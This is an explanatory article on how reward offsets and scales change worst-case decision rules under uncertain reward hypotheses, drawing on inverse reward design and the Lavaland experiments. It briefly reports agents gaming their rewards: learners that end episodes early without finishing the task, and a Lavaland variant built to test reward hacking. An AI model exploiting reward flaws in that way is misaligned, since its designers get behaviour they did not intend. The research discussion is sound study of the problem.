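# Reward scale and normalization in worst-case comparisons across reward hypotheses

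## What a reward function fixes and what it leaves open

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A designer supplies the reward function, the rule that assigns the score, and designers make mistakes. Some researchers therefore build agents that treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted and consider every candidate reward function consistent with that evidence. When the candidates disagree, one cautious rule is to choose the behaviour whose lowest score across them is highest. But which candidate gives the lowest score depends on how each one is written, including details that would not affect behaviour if that candidate were the only one.

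*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target across open country. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The function has no penalty for lava, which she did not anticipate, so the robot drives straight through it when it later encounters some.

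The paper's remedy starts from the fact that Alice's training maps had no lava. In the experiments, these maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava. On a map without lava, a reward function with a huge lava penalty produces the same behaviour as one with no penalty or one with a bonus, so Alice's numbers are no evidence of which she meant. A robot that takes this into account and plans with some caution goes round the lava.

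The reward function Alice wrote is the proxy reward. Each candidate for what she really meant is a reward hypothesis.

### Policies, returns and feature counts

A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The return of a policy π under a reward function, written J(π), is the expected total reward from following it. Some set-ups sum rewards over a fixed number of steps. Others let the agent run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite.

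Many of the papers in this area use linear rewards. The designer picks measurable features, such as "this cell is grass", and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the convenient consequence that the return is a weighted sum too:

J(π) = w · μ(π)

Here w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the list of feature counts, the expected (possibly discounted) total of each feature under policy π. The features can be complicated functions of the state, so requiring the reward to be linear in them is less restrictive than it seems.

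In one of the lava experiments, the proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for each dirt cell and −0.2 for each grass cell. A route to the target over six dirt cells and two grass cells has a return of 1 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, whatever the weight on lava, because it crosses no lava. A second route, with two lava cells in place of the grass cells, has a return of 1.6 plus twice the lava weight. If that weight is 0, the second route has the higher return, but if it is −10, the second route's return is −18.4. Two hypotheses can therefore agree on every training map and still differ by 20 on the return of a route in a new map.

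Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the robot's uncertainty as a posterior, the probability distribution over reward hypotheses given the evidence. They assume that the better a proxy's training behaviour is by Alice's real standards, the more likely she is to write that proxy. The probability of a proxy given true weights w is proportional to exp(β w · μ̃), where μ̃ is the feature counts that the proxy produces in training and β is how competent a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each w given the proxy. Since every proxy yields a lava count of zero in training, the lava weight drops out of the calculation, and the robot remains exactly as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

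### Different numbers, same preferences

A positive affine transformation replaces a reward function r with a·r + b, where a is a positive number and b is a constant added at every step. If every episode lasts N steps, each policy's return changes from J(π) to a·J(π) + bN. In the discounted infinite-horizon case, it becomes a·J(π) + b/(1 − γ). Both cases preserve the ranking of policies, because every return is multiplied by the same positive number and increased by the same constant. The multiplier a is the scale, and the constant added to every return is the offset.

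A reward function should rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that finding the best policy is usually infeasible in a complex environment. A learner therefore has to choose among imperfect policies, and a reward function that ranks only the best policies correctly is little help with that choice.

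Like affine transformations, potential-based shaping is a harmless change to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ, called the potential, can be any function of the state. Along a path the added terms cancel, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that in the long run only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state s₀, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. For tasks that end, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual extra condition that the potential must be zero in every terminal state.

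Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, in a given discounted environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if a combination of three operations turns one into the other. These are potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Adding a constant b to every reward is a case of shaping, with a potential of −b/(1 − γ) in every state, where γ is the discount factor.

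More evidence mostly does not settle the offset. The same paper considers a demonstrator who chooses better actions more often, with a known amount of noise, and shows that even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy determines the reward function only up to shaping and the bookkeeping change. The policy does determine the scale here, but only because the researcher has assumed the noise level. A person with strong preferences and noisy choices behaves just like one with weaker preferences and less noise. If the demonstrator acts perfectly, the scale stays open as well.

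Inverse reward design has the same gap. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a fixed vector to all the features in training leaves their posterior unchanged. This addition shifts a path's reward under weights w by w times that vector, a different amount for each hypothesis. The robot's beliefs about what Alice meant therefore give it no reason to choose one set of offsets over another.

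### Episodes that can end early

The one large exception to b being harmless is when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. Adding b at each step then adds b times the policy's expected number of steps to its expected return. That amount can differ between policies, so a positive b favors longer episodes and a negative b favors shorter ones.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest path there. Adding 2 to every reward means that each step earns 1 point, and the best policy is then to never reach the goal.

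*DERAIL* (2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, isolates the problem in a task with three states. The agent can move between the first two until the time limit, or enter the third and end the episode. In one version every reward is +1, and in the other every reward is −1. A learning algorithm that tends to assign negative rewards everywhere will do well on the second version and badly on the first. Its good score on the second comes from that bias, not from anything it has learned about the task.

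The effect also appears in larger experiments. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares versions of a method that learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In every environment, agents trained on all-positive rewards failed to learn the task and ran every episode to the time limit. All-negative rewards worked better when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, agents trained on negative rewards had shorter episodes and succeeded less often because they had learned to end episodes without finishing the task.

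The usual evidence can fail to reveal a constant that matters. Knox and colleagues study people's comparisons of two equal-length clips of behaviour, under the common assumption that people favour the clip with the larger total reward. A constant added to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount, so no number of comparisons can determine it. In their grid-world experiments, learning under this assumption failed catastrophically until they added a stopgap fix.

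*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one solution, which is to treat the episode as if it never ends. After termination, the agent stays in a final state forever and collects zero reward at each step. This works because every episode then has the same (infinite) length, and zero is stipulated as a reference point, the reward the agent gets at each step once the task is over. From here on, "offset" means a constant added to every policy's return. Adding a constant to the reward at each step in a task of variable length changes the task itself, so it does not count as an offset.

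### Choosing under several hypotheses

Let Jᵢ(π) be the return of policy π under hypothesis i, and pᵢ the posterior probability of that hypothesis. Four rules come up often.

- Expected return picks the policy with the highest average return across hypotheses, weighted by probability: maximise Σᵢ pᵢ Jᵢ(π).
- Maximin picks the policy whose lowest return is highest: maximise minᵢ Jᵢ(π).
- Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α picks the policy with the highest average return over the worst 1 − α share of cases (the worst 5 per cent at α = 0.95): maximise, over both π and a cut-off σ, the quantity σ − [1/(1 − α)] Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, σ − Jᵢ(π)).
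- Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest shortfall from the best available policy is smallest: minimise maxᵢ [Bᵢ − Jᵢ(π)], where Bᵢ is the highest return any policy achieves under hypothesis i.

The CVaR formula is the one Brown and colleagues use for a finite sample of reward functions. The regret and maximin formulas follow Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which uses a set of feasible rewards without assigning them probabilities.

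Maximizing expected return, which seems the natural choice, uses only the mean of the posterior when rewards are linear. The average of wᵢ · μ(π) over the hypotheses equals w̄ · μ(π), where w̄ is the average weight vector, so the agent can plan with the mean reward alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves the same for random reward functions in general, adapting an older result by Ramachandran and Amir. Suppose Alice's robot thinks lava weights of −10 and +10 are equally likely. The mean is 0, so the robot values the lava route at 1.6 and the grass route at 1.2, and it drives into the lava, as it would have if it had taken the proxy literally.

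In their paper on Markovian rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function reproduces the maximin ranking of policies, unless one hypothesis gives the lowest return for every policy. This is because when an agent can earn a point under either one hypothesis or another, the better choice may depend on how many points it already has under each, and an ordinary reward function does not depend on those totals.

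This is why designers who want the robot to take its own uncertainty into account turn to the other rules. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the job. A self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, but a mistake matters much less when a vacuum cleaner meets a strange pattern on the carpet.

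With a single reward hypothesis, the zero point and unit of the returns don't matter, because the returns are used only to rank policies. Cautious rules such as maximin also compare returns across hypotheses, which is like deciding whether 20 degrees Celsius is colder than 50 degrees Fahrenheit by comparing 20 with 50. Unlike temperatures, reward hypotheses have no conversion formula, since each would recommend the same behaviour with any other offset and any other positive scale. Subtracting a large enough constant from all the returns under one hypothesis makes that hypothesis the worst case for every policy, so maximin ignores the rest.

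## How an arbitrary offset or scale changes the choice

Even a moderate offset can change what a cautious agent does. Suppose a robot can stay put, take a long path over familiar ground, or take a shortcut over terrain that never appeared in training. Two reward hypotheses remain. If the terrain is harmless, the shortcut is better because it is quicker. If the terrain is harmful, the harm from crossing it far outweighs the time saved. The table gives each policy's return under both hypotheses, followed by two rewritten versions of the returns under "harmful".

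| | Stay put | Long path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return if harmless | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Return if harmful | 0 | 6 | −10 |
| Lowest return | 0 | **6** | −10 |
| Return if harmful, plus 20 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 6 | **9** |
| Return if harmful, plus 20, then halved | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Lowest return | 0 | **6** | 5 |

With the original numbers, maximin picks the long path. Adding 20 to every return under "harmful" doesn't change the gaps between policies under that hypothesis, and the long path is still 6 better than staying put and 16 better than the shortcut. But every policy now has a lower return under "harmless" than under "harmful", so the worst case is always the "harmless" return and maximin picks the shortcut. A robot built to be careful about the terrain therefore acts as if it were sure the terrain is safe. Halving the shifted returns makes maximin pick the long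 path again, because the shortcut's return under "harmful" drops to 5, which is less than the 6 that the long path guarantees.

The switch to the shortcut comes when the offset passes 16. Subtracting 16 from "harmless" would have the same effect, since only the difference between the two offsets matters. Once the offset is 20, the long path returns if the scale of "harmful" falls below 0.6. Staying put never wins, because the long path is better under both hypotheses however anyone writes them. (Minimax regret picks the long path in all three versions; in the original one, the largest regrets are 9, 3 and 16.)

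### If the robot can randomize

The table compares only fixed policies, but an agent that chooses at random can sometimes guarantee a higher reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) treats maximin as a game in which one player chooses the policy and an opponent chooses the reward function, and compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where anyone who always plays rock will lose to paper. In an example from *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one action earns 3 points per step on one objective and nothing on another, and a second action does the reverse. Always taking the same action guarantees nothing, but taking each half the time guarantees an average of 1.5 points per step on both objectives.

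Randomizing removes the sudden jump in the robot's choice, though the offset still matters. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut with probability q and the long path otherwise, and let c be the offset added to "harmful". Its expected return is 6 + 3q if the terrain is harmless and 6 + c − 16q if it is harmful. For any c between 0 and 19, the lower of these is highest when they are equal, which gives

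q = c/19.

So the robot never crosses the terrain when c = 0, crosses it half the time when c = 9.5, and always crosses it from c = 19 onwards. The probability of crossing depends on c, even though c carries no information about the terrain. In the last version in the table, with the returns shifted and halved, the robot would take the shortcut 7 times out of 11 and guarantee itself about 7.9 instead of 6.

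### Averages ignore offsets but not scales

Offsets do not change how policies rank by expected return. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the averages in the original table are 0, 6 and −0.5, so the long path has the highest average. Adding 20 to every return under "harmful" raises all three averages by 10, which leaves their order unchanged. In general, an offset bᵢ on hypothesis i, which has probability pᵢ, adds the same amount, pᵢbᵢ, to every policy's average.

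Scales are another matter. Multiplying the original returns under "harmful" by 0.1 gives 0, 0.6 and −1. The averages become 0, 3.3 and 4, and the robot takes the shortcut. With a scale of aᵢ on each hypothesis, the quantity to maximise is

Σᵢ pᵢaᵢJᵢ(π).

This ranks policies exactly as if the scales were all 1 and the probability of hypothesis i were proportional to pᵢaᵢ. In the example, the products are 0.5 for "harmless" and 0.05 for "harmful", so a robot that gives harm a 1 in 2 chance acts like one that gives it a 1 in 11 chance. Someone watching its choices could not tell whether it thinks harm is unlikely or mild.

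The long path and the shortcut tie when the scale of "harmful" is exactly 3/16. A smaller scale favours the shortcut, and a larger one favours the long path. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) proves that for almost every choice of positive weights, all the best solutions give the same value on each objective, so ties like this one are exceptional. A small change in scale therefore usually leaves the choice of policy unchanged, but near a tie it can replace one policy with a very different one.

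Engineers face the same problem when they train a model on several reward signals at once. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no checks with continuous scores from a reward model, and warns that if the signals are simply added, those with larger numerical ranges dominate and can outweigh smaller but critical ones. *MO-GRPO* (2025) notes that the scale of a neural reward model is often unclear. It also proves that rescaling or shifting a reward function can change the preferences of GRPO, a common training method that scores each response relative to others in its group. A weighted sum works the same way for training signals and reward hypotheses, even though every signal is supposed to count and at most one hypothesis is right.

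### Where the offsets come from

Nobody would add 20 to one hypothesis on purpose. It can happen by accident, though, when an engineer decides how to record the features.

With linear rewards, adding a fixed vector φ₀ to the features of every trajectory gives the hypothesis with weights wᵢ an offset of wᵢ · φ₀. If none of the weight vectors is a weighted sum of the others, the equations wᵢ · φ₀ = bᵢ have a solution φ₀ for any list of offsets bᵢ.

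In the example with three policies, such a shift can come from an ordinary choice about how to define a feature. Suppose one feature measures each policy's benefit before any harm (0, 6 or 9), and another is 1 if the route crosses unfamiliar terrain and 0 otherwise. "Harmless" gives the second feature a weight of 0 and "harmful" gives it −19, which produces the original table. A second engineer instead records whether a route keeps to familiar ground, so the feature is 1 for staying put and for the long path, and 0 for the shortcut. To express the same preferences, "harmful" now needs a weight of +19. The penalty for crossing has become a bonus for not crossing, which raises every return under "harmful" by 19, to 19, 25 and 9. The lowest returns across the two hypotheses are now 0, 6 and 9, so the second engineer's robot takes the shortcut.

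In the appendix to their paper on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two actions, whose features are φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from both gives the second action a return of zero under every hypothesis. The first action's return becomes wᵢ · (φ₁ − φ₂), which is negative under any hypothesis that prefers the second. The agent therefore takes the second action unless every hypothesis prefers the first. Subtracting φ₁ instead gives the first action the same advantage, so when the hypotheses disagree, the agent takes whichever action's features were subtracted. The paper calls this clearly undesirable, because the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary.

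The same trick can send Alice's robot into the lava. With lava weights of −10 and +10, as before, the lava route has a return of −18.4 or 21.6, against 1.2 for the grass route, so maximin picks the grass. If we subtract the lava route's feature counts from those of both routes, the lava route has a return of 0 in both cases, and the grass route has 19.6 if Alice hates lava and −20.4 if she loves it, so maximin picks the lava. The robot's beliefs about Alice haven't changed, but the worst case is now missing out on lava that she might have wanted.

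Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a planner that takes the lowest reward separately at each step. The two planners maximise different quantities:

- Whole trajectory: minᵢ Σₜ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)
- Each step: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

Here φ(sₜ) is the list of features of the state at step t. Taking the minimum at each step is more conservative because the worst-case hypothesis can change from step to step. For example, suppose a two-cell route earns −5 and then 5 under hypothesis A, and 5 and then −5 under hypothesis B. Its total is 0 under both, but its step-by-step minimums add up to −10.

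An offset can also change this planner's choice. Suppose another two-cell route earns −1 per cell under both hypotheses, for a step-by-step score of −2. The planner prefers it to the first route. If B's rewards all go up by 10, the first route's score rises to 0 while the second stays at −2, so the planner now prefers the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they tested three ways of supplying one.

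### Which policies offsets can select

How much freedom do the offsets give? Take any policy π₀, and under each hypothesis subtract the return of π₀ from the return of every policy. The offset for hypothesis i is then −Jᵢ(π₀), and π₀ has a return of zero under every hypothesis. The lowest return of any other policy π is

minᵢ [Jᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π₀)].

This is above zero only if π does better than π₀ under every hypothesis. If no policy does, the highest worst case is zero, and π₀ is a maximin choice. Any policy that never does worse than π₀ and exactly matches it under some hypothesis is then also a maximin choice. If every alternative does worse than π₀ under at least one hypothesis, π₀ is the only maximin choice.

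The condition is also necessary when the number of hypotheses is finite. If some policy has a strictly higher return than π₀ under every hypothesis, it still does after any offsets and positive scales. Its lowest return is then higher than π₀'s, so the worst-case comparison cannot select π₀.

The offsets can therefore select exactly those policies that no other policy beats under every hypothesis. Such policies are usually called weakly Pareto optimal. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) defines an option in any problem with several objectives as weakly Pareto optimal if no other feasible option is strictly better on all of them.

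In the table, this rules out only staying put. Subtracting the long path's returns gives lowest returns of −6 for staying put, 0 for the long path and −16 for the shortcut, so the long path wins. Subtracting the shortcut's returns gives −9, −3 and 0, so the shortcut wins. The first choice agrees with the original table because the long path's return is 6 under both hypotheses, so subtracting it shifts both equally.

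Adding hypotheses makes the problem worse, because a policy is ruled out regardless of offsets only if it loses under every hypothesis. For example, a third hypothesis might be that the designer wanted the robot not to move at all, with returns of 0, −5 and −5. No policy then beats staying put under every hypothesis, and maximin picks staying put with these returns. Adding 11 to every return under the third hypothesis switches the choice to the long path. Adding 15 instead, along with 20 to every return under "harmful", switches it to the shortcut. In the extreme case, one hypothesis gives every policy the same return, so no policy can be strictly better than another under every hypothesis. For any policy, some set of offsets then makes it a maximin choice, though perhaps a tied one.

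A designer who adds hypotheses to make a robot more careful may therefore widen the range of behaviour that arbitrary offsets and scales can produce. The theorem guarantees only that maximin will not pick a policy if some other policy is better under every hypothesis.

### What scales can do on their own

Scales have the same power when the returns are positive. Divide every return under hypothesis i by Jᵢ(π₀), so that π₀ has a return of 1 under each. Any other policy has a lowest return of

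minᵢ [Jᵢ(π)/Jᵢ(π₀)],

which exceeds 1 only if that policy is strictly better than π₀ under every hypothesis. The rest of the argument is as before. Only the returns of π₀ need to be positive, and if they are all negative, dividing by their absolute values works just as well.

In the version of the table with 20 added to "harmful", the long path has returns of 6 and 26, and the shortcut has 9 and 10. Dividing "harmless" by 6 and "harmful" by 26 gives the long path a lowest return of 1 and the shortcut about 0.38, so the long path is selected. Dividing by 9 and 10 instead gives the shortcut a lowest return of 1 and the long path about 0.67, so the shortcut is selected. In the original table, no choice of scales can select the shortcut, because its return under "harmful" stays negative while the long path's returns stay positive. Scaling cannot change a return's sign, so the offsets limit which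 choices the scales can produce.

Researchers in multi-objective optimization use this freedom deliberately. In the weighted Chebyshev method, they measure how far each option falls short of an ideal value on every objective, multiply the shortfalls by positive weights, and minimise the largest. They set the ideal slightly beyond the best value that any option achieves, so every shortfall is positive. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions* states that an option is then weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it solves this problem for some set of positive weights. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* notes that the method can find all such options even when the problem is not convex. This is useful to someone who wants to see every reasonable compromise, but if a robot acts on a single set of weights that nobody chose, those weights may determine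 which option it picks.

Maximin can choose a policy that no weighted sum of returns would choose. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) under two hypotheses. Maximin picks the middle policy, but expected return never does, whatever the probabilities and scales, because a weighted average of the two returns is always 4 for the middle policy and at least 5 for one of the others. If the agent can randomize, maximin also rejects the middle policy, because tossing a coin between the other two gives an expected return of 5 under both hypotheses.

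### Transformations that change nothing

Eysenbach and Levine prove that multiplying every reward function in the set by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them does not change the maximin policy. When all episodes have the same length, every policy's lowest return changes in the same way, so the ranking stays the same. For example, doubling all the returns in the original table and adding 5 changes the lowest returns from 0, 6 and −10 to 5, 17 and −15, and the long path still has the highest.

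Decision theorists have long distinguished this kind of change from one that affects a single hypothesis. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) sets out John Milnor's conditions for choosing when the probabilities of the possible states of the world are unknown. Reward hypotheses can be treated as those states. Milnor's "linearity" requires the choice to stay the same when all utilities are multiplied by the same positive number and shifted by the same amount. "Column linearity" requires it to stay the same when the same amount is added to every option's utility in one state. Maximin satisfies linearity but violates column linearity, as adding 20 to "harmful" shows.

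Changing maximin's tie-breaking or other details would not fix this. Milnor proved that averaging the utilities with equal weights is the only rule that satisfies column linearity along with four basic conditions, which require choices to be consistent across menus, to avoid options that are worse in every state, and not to depend on how the states are labelled. This rule is the expected return with equal odds from the earlier example, so offsets don't affect its choices, but the scale of each hypothesis still does.

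It is also safe to include many versions of each hypothesis if every hypothesis gets the same range of scales and offsets. Suppose every return in the original table can be multiplied by anything from 0.5 to 2 and then shifted by anything from −5 to 5. The lowest returns become −5, −2 and −25, and the long path still ranks first. In general, a policy with a higher lowest return before the change also has a higher one after it. But if the returns under "harmful" already include the extra 20, applying the same range to both hypotheses does not correct for it, and the shortcut still ranks first.

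The range of allowed constants also has to be limited. Eysenbach and Levine caution that being robust to one transformed set is different from being robust to all such sets at once. If any constant is allowed, every policy's worst case is minus infinity, so the rule cannot rank the policies.

Regret has a similar problem when the scale of rewards is unlimited. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations and then act in a new environment. The set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations is unbounded. In one of their examples, every policy has infinite worst-case regret over this set, so minimax regret ranks them all equally.

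The usual remedy is to require every reward to lie between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that the bias this limit introduces is unclear. They do show that treating all reward functions within the limits as equally likely favors some policies over others. An environment with two states and two actions has four policies that always take the same action in a given state. As the discount factor approaches 1, one of them is optimal for a sixth of the reward functions, whereas an even split would give it a quarter.

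Under the same limits, maximin on returns can fail to distinguish between policies. If the expert acts perfectly, a reward of −1 for everything fits any demonstration, since it makes all behaviour equally good. Every policy then has the same worst case, the lowest possible return. Other methods fix the offset or scale of each reward hypothesis before comparing them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) requires every candidate reward to have a mean of zero and a variance of one under a reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) subtracts a separate baseline from each learned reward before taking the lowest.

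## Measuring returns against training-time behaviour

An offset cancels out if the robot measures every policy against a fixed reference under the same hypothesis. When every return under "harmful" goes up by 20, the reference return goes up by 20 as well, and the differences stay the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to repair their planner. They give each sampled weight vector wᵢ its own reference return cᵢ, and the robot looks for the trajectory ξ that maximises

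minᵢ [wᵢ · φ(ξ) − cᵢ],

where φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along ξ.

Subtracting the return of training-time behaviour would be pointless with a single reward hypothesis. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, for an agent that maximises CVaR under one fixed reward function, subtracting the reward of a fixed trajectory leaves the gap between any two policies unchanged.

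### Why the posterior ignores offsets and the planner does not

Under each hypothesis, the probabilities of all the proxies Alice could have written must add up to 1, so the posterior divides by a total over them:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · μ̃) / Σ exp(β w · μ̃′)

As before, μ̃ is the training feature counts of her actual proxy, and μ̃′ is those of each possible proxy. Adding a fixed vector φ₀ to the counts of every training trajectory multiplies both the numerator and every term of the sum by exp(β w · φ₀). This factor cancels, so a hypothesis does not become more probable by giving every trajectory a high return.

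The sum is hard to compute because each possible proxy poses its own planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies and solves for each. The other replaces the sum over proxies with Z(w)^β, where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(ξ)) over all training trajectories. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

β [w · μ̃ − log Z(w)].

The inference step measures the training return against a reference, log Z(w), which cancels any shift in the features. The planner has no such term, so the same shift can change which hypothesis gives the lowest return.

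Sampling may make the problem worse, but the robot needs a reference return even with an exact posterior. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes the problem to approximate inference. Its explanation is that each sampled weight vector belongs to a family with the same preferences but different absolute values, and that perfect inference would include the whole family, so the differences would cancel. The two-action example, which the same chapter repeats, suggests otherwise, because the zero point matters there however accurately the robot computes the posterior. The earlier lava example has no sampling error either.

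### Three reference returns

The simplest reference point is the initial state. The designer sets its features to zero, which gives it the same value under every hypothesis. When the hypotheses disagree about nearly everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is. This makes sense if people have already arranged the surroundings to suit themselves, since acting is then more likely to spoil things than doing nothing. It makes less sense when staying still is dangerous, as it is for a car in the middle lane of a motorway.

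A second option uses the training feature counts, so that cᵢ = wᵢ · μ̃. When uncertain about the reward, the robot tries to reproduce the feature counts it would get by optimizing the proxy reward in training. Hadfield-Menell compares this to adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent copies an expert closely enough to do well even under the least favourable reward function. If the hypotheses include weight vectors of length 1 in every direction, the lowest value of w · [φ(ξ) − μ̃] is minus the distance between φ(ξ) and μ̃, so the robot picks the trajectory whose counts are closest to the training ones. It deliberately departs from them only once the evidence has ruled out enough hypotheses that some trajectory scores higher than the training counts under all the rest.

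Measuring returns against training-time behaviour undoes the encoding that sent Alice's robot into the lava. Suppose the training route crossed six dirt cells and two grass cells on the way to the target, for a return of 1.2. Subtracting the lava route's counts from every route's counts changes both the training return and the grass route's return to 19.6 or −20.4, depending on the hypothesis, so the grass route's relative return is still zero under both. The lava route's relative return is −19.6 or 20.4. Its worst case is lower, so the robot takes the grass route.

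The third option is log Z again, this time over the trajectories available at deployment:

cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)).

The log Z normalization comes from the maximum-entropy trajectory distribution, which models a noisy agent that follows ξ with probability exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ))/Z. Subtracting log Z turns the return into the logarithm of that probability. The robot therefore avoids trajectories that would be very unlikely for a noisy agent pursuing any one of the hypotheses. It has no fallback behaviour, and when the hypotheses disagree it chooses a compromise.

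The table applies the three options to the earlier example, assuming the three policies are the only trajectories. Staying put serves as the initial state, and the long path serves as the training behaviour.

| Reference | Reference return if harmless, if harmful | Stay put, lowest | Long path, lowest | Shortcut, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0, 0 | 0 | **6** | −10 |
| Training feature counts | 6, 6 | −6 | **0** | −16 |
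| Log Z | 9.05, 6.00 | −9.05 | **−3.05** | −16.00 |

The log Z constants are log(e⁰ + e⁶ + e⁹) ≈ 9.05 if the terrain is harmless and log(e⁰ + e⁶ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 6.00 if it is harmful. A noisy agent would take the long path about 5 per cent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. It would take the shortcut across harmful terrain about once in nine million tries.

The robot takes the long path under all three options, and adding 20 to every return under "harmful" changes none of these figures. The defaults give different results once we bring back the hypothesis that the designer wanted the robot to stay still, under which the returns are 0, −5 and −5. The lowest returns relative to the initial state are now 0, −5 and −10, so the robot stays put. Relative to the training behaviour, they are −6, 0 and −16, so it takes the long path. Using log Z gives −9.05, −5.01 and −16.00,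 which also favours the long path.

### Log Z as a smoothed maximum

The log Z figures are close to the largest regrets in the original table (9, 3 and 16) with the sign reversed. This happens because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials. If Bᵢ is the highest return under hypothesis i and there are n trajectories, then

Bᵢ ≤ log Z ≤ Bᵢ + log n.

Choosing the policy with the highest worst case after subtracting log Z is therefore close to minimax regret, with an error of at most log n for n policies, or about 1.1 for three.

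The error can be much larger on a real map, where log Z also depends on how many good routes there are. Suppose the shortcut consists of 11 moves east and 11 moves south across open ground. The robot can make those moves in 705,432 orders. If each order has the same returns as the original shortcut, log Z rises to 22.47 under "harmless" but only to 6.08 under "harmful". The long path's worst case is now −16.47 and the shortcut's is −16.08, so the robot takes the shortcut. Minimax regret still picks the long path, because adding equally good routes does not change the best return.

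Subtracting log Z removes offsets exactly, since adding b to every return also adds b to log Z, but it does not remove differences in scale. Multiplying the original returns under "harmful" by 0.1 makes the lowest relative returns −9.05, −3.05 and −2.16, and the robot takes the shortcut. With the long path as the reference, the same change does not affect the robot's choice, because the long path's relative return is zero at any scale.

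### Taking the minimum at every step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to choose between taking one minimum over the whole trajectory and taking a separate minimum at each step. With one minimum, a cell has no fixed reward, because its contribution depends on which hypothesis is worst for the rest of the route. Standard planners add up rewards cell by cell, so they can't be used, and the paper suggests linear programming instead. Separate minimums give each cell one pessimistic reward that a standard planner can use.

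But when the robot takes a separate minimum at each step, matching the training behaviour overall no longer guarantees it a score of zero. The robot now subtracts the average training features at each step. Suppose training was half dirt and half grass, and that one hypothesis gives dirt 1 and grass −1 while another does the reverse. The average training reward is then zero under both hypotheses, and so is the total for a ten-step test route with the same mix. A single minimum over the whole route therefore gives a relative return of zero. Separate minimums give −10, because at every step one of the hypotheses gives the terrain −1.

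### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a grid world called Lavaland, where they counted how often the robot entered lava that the designer had not planned for. In the simplest version, the robot has a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Another version tests reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function. Two sensors always agree in training, but at test time one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A cautious robot should head for the target that both sensors identify.

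Two harder versions have no lava indicator. The robot instead observes 50 numbers in each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer either fits the proxy directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, or trains a classifier to identify the terrain and assigns weights to its output.

In both simple versions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The results were similar when the proxy used the raw numbers. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

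Before these experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner by testing all six combinations of the two kinds of minimum and the three reference returns on the two simple versions. The kind of minimum made the biggest difference, and taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust. The training feature counts did best among the reference returns.

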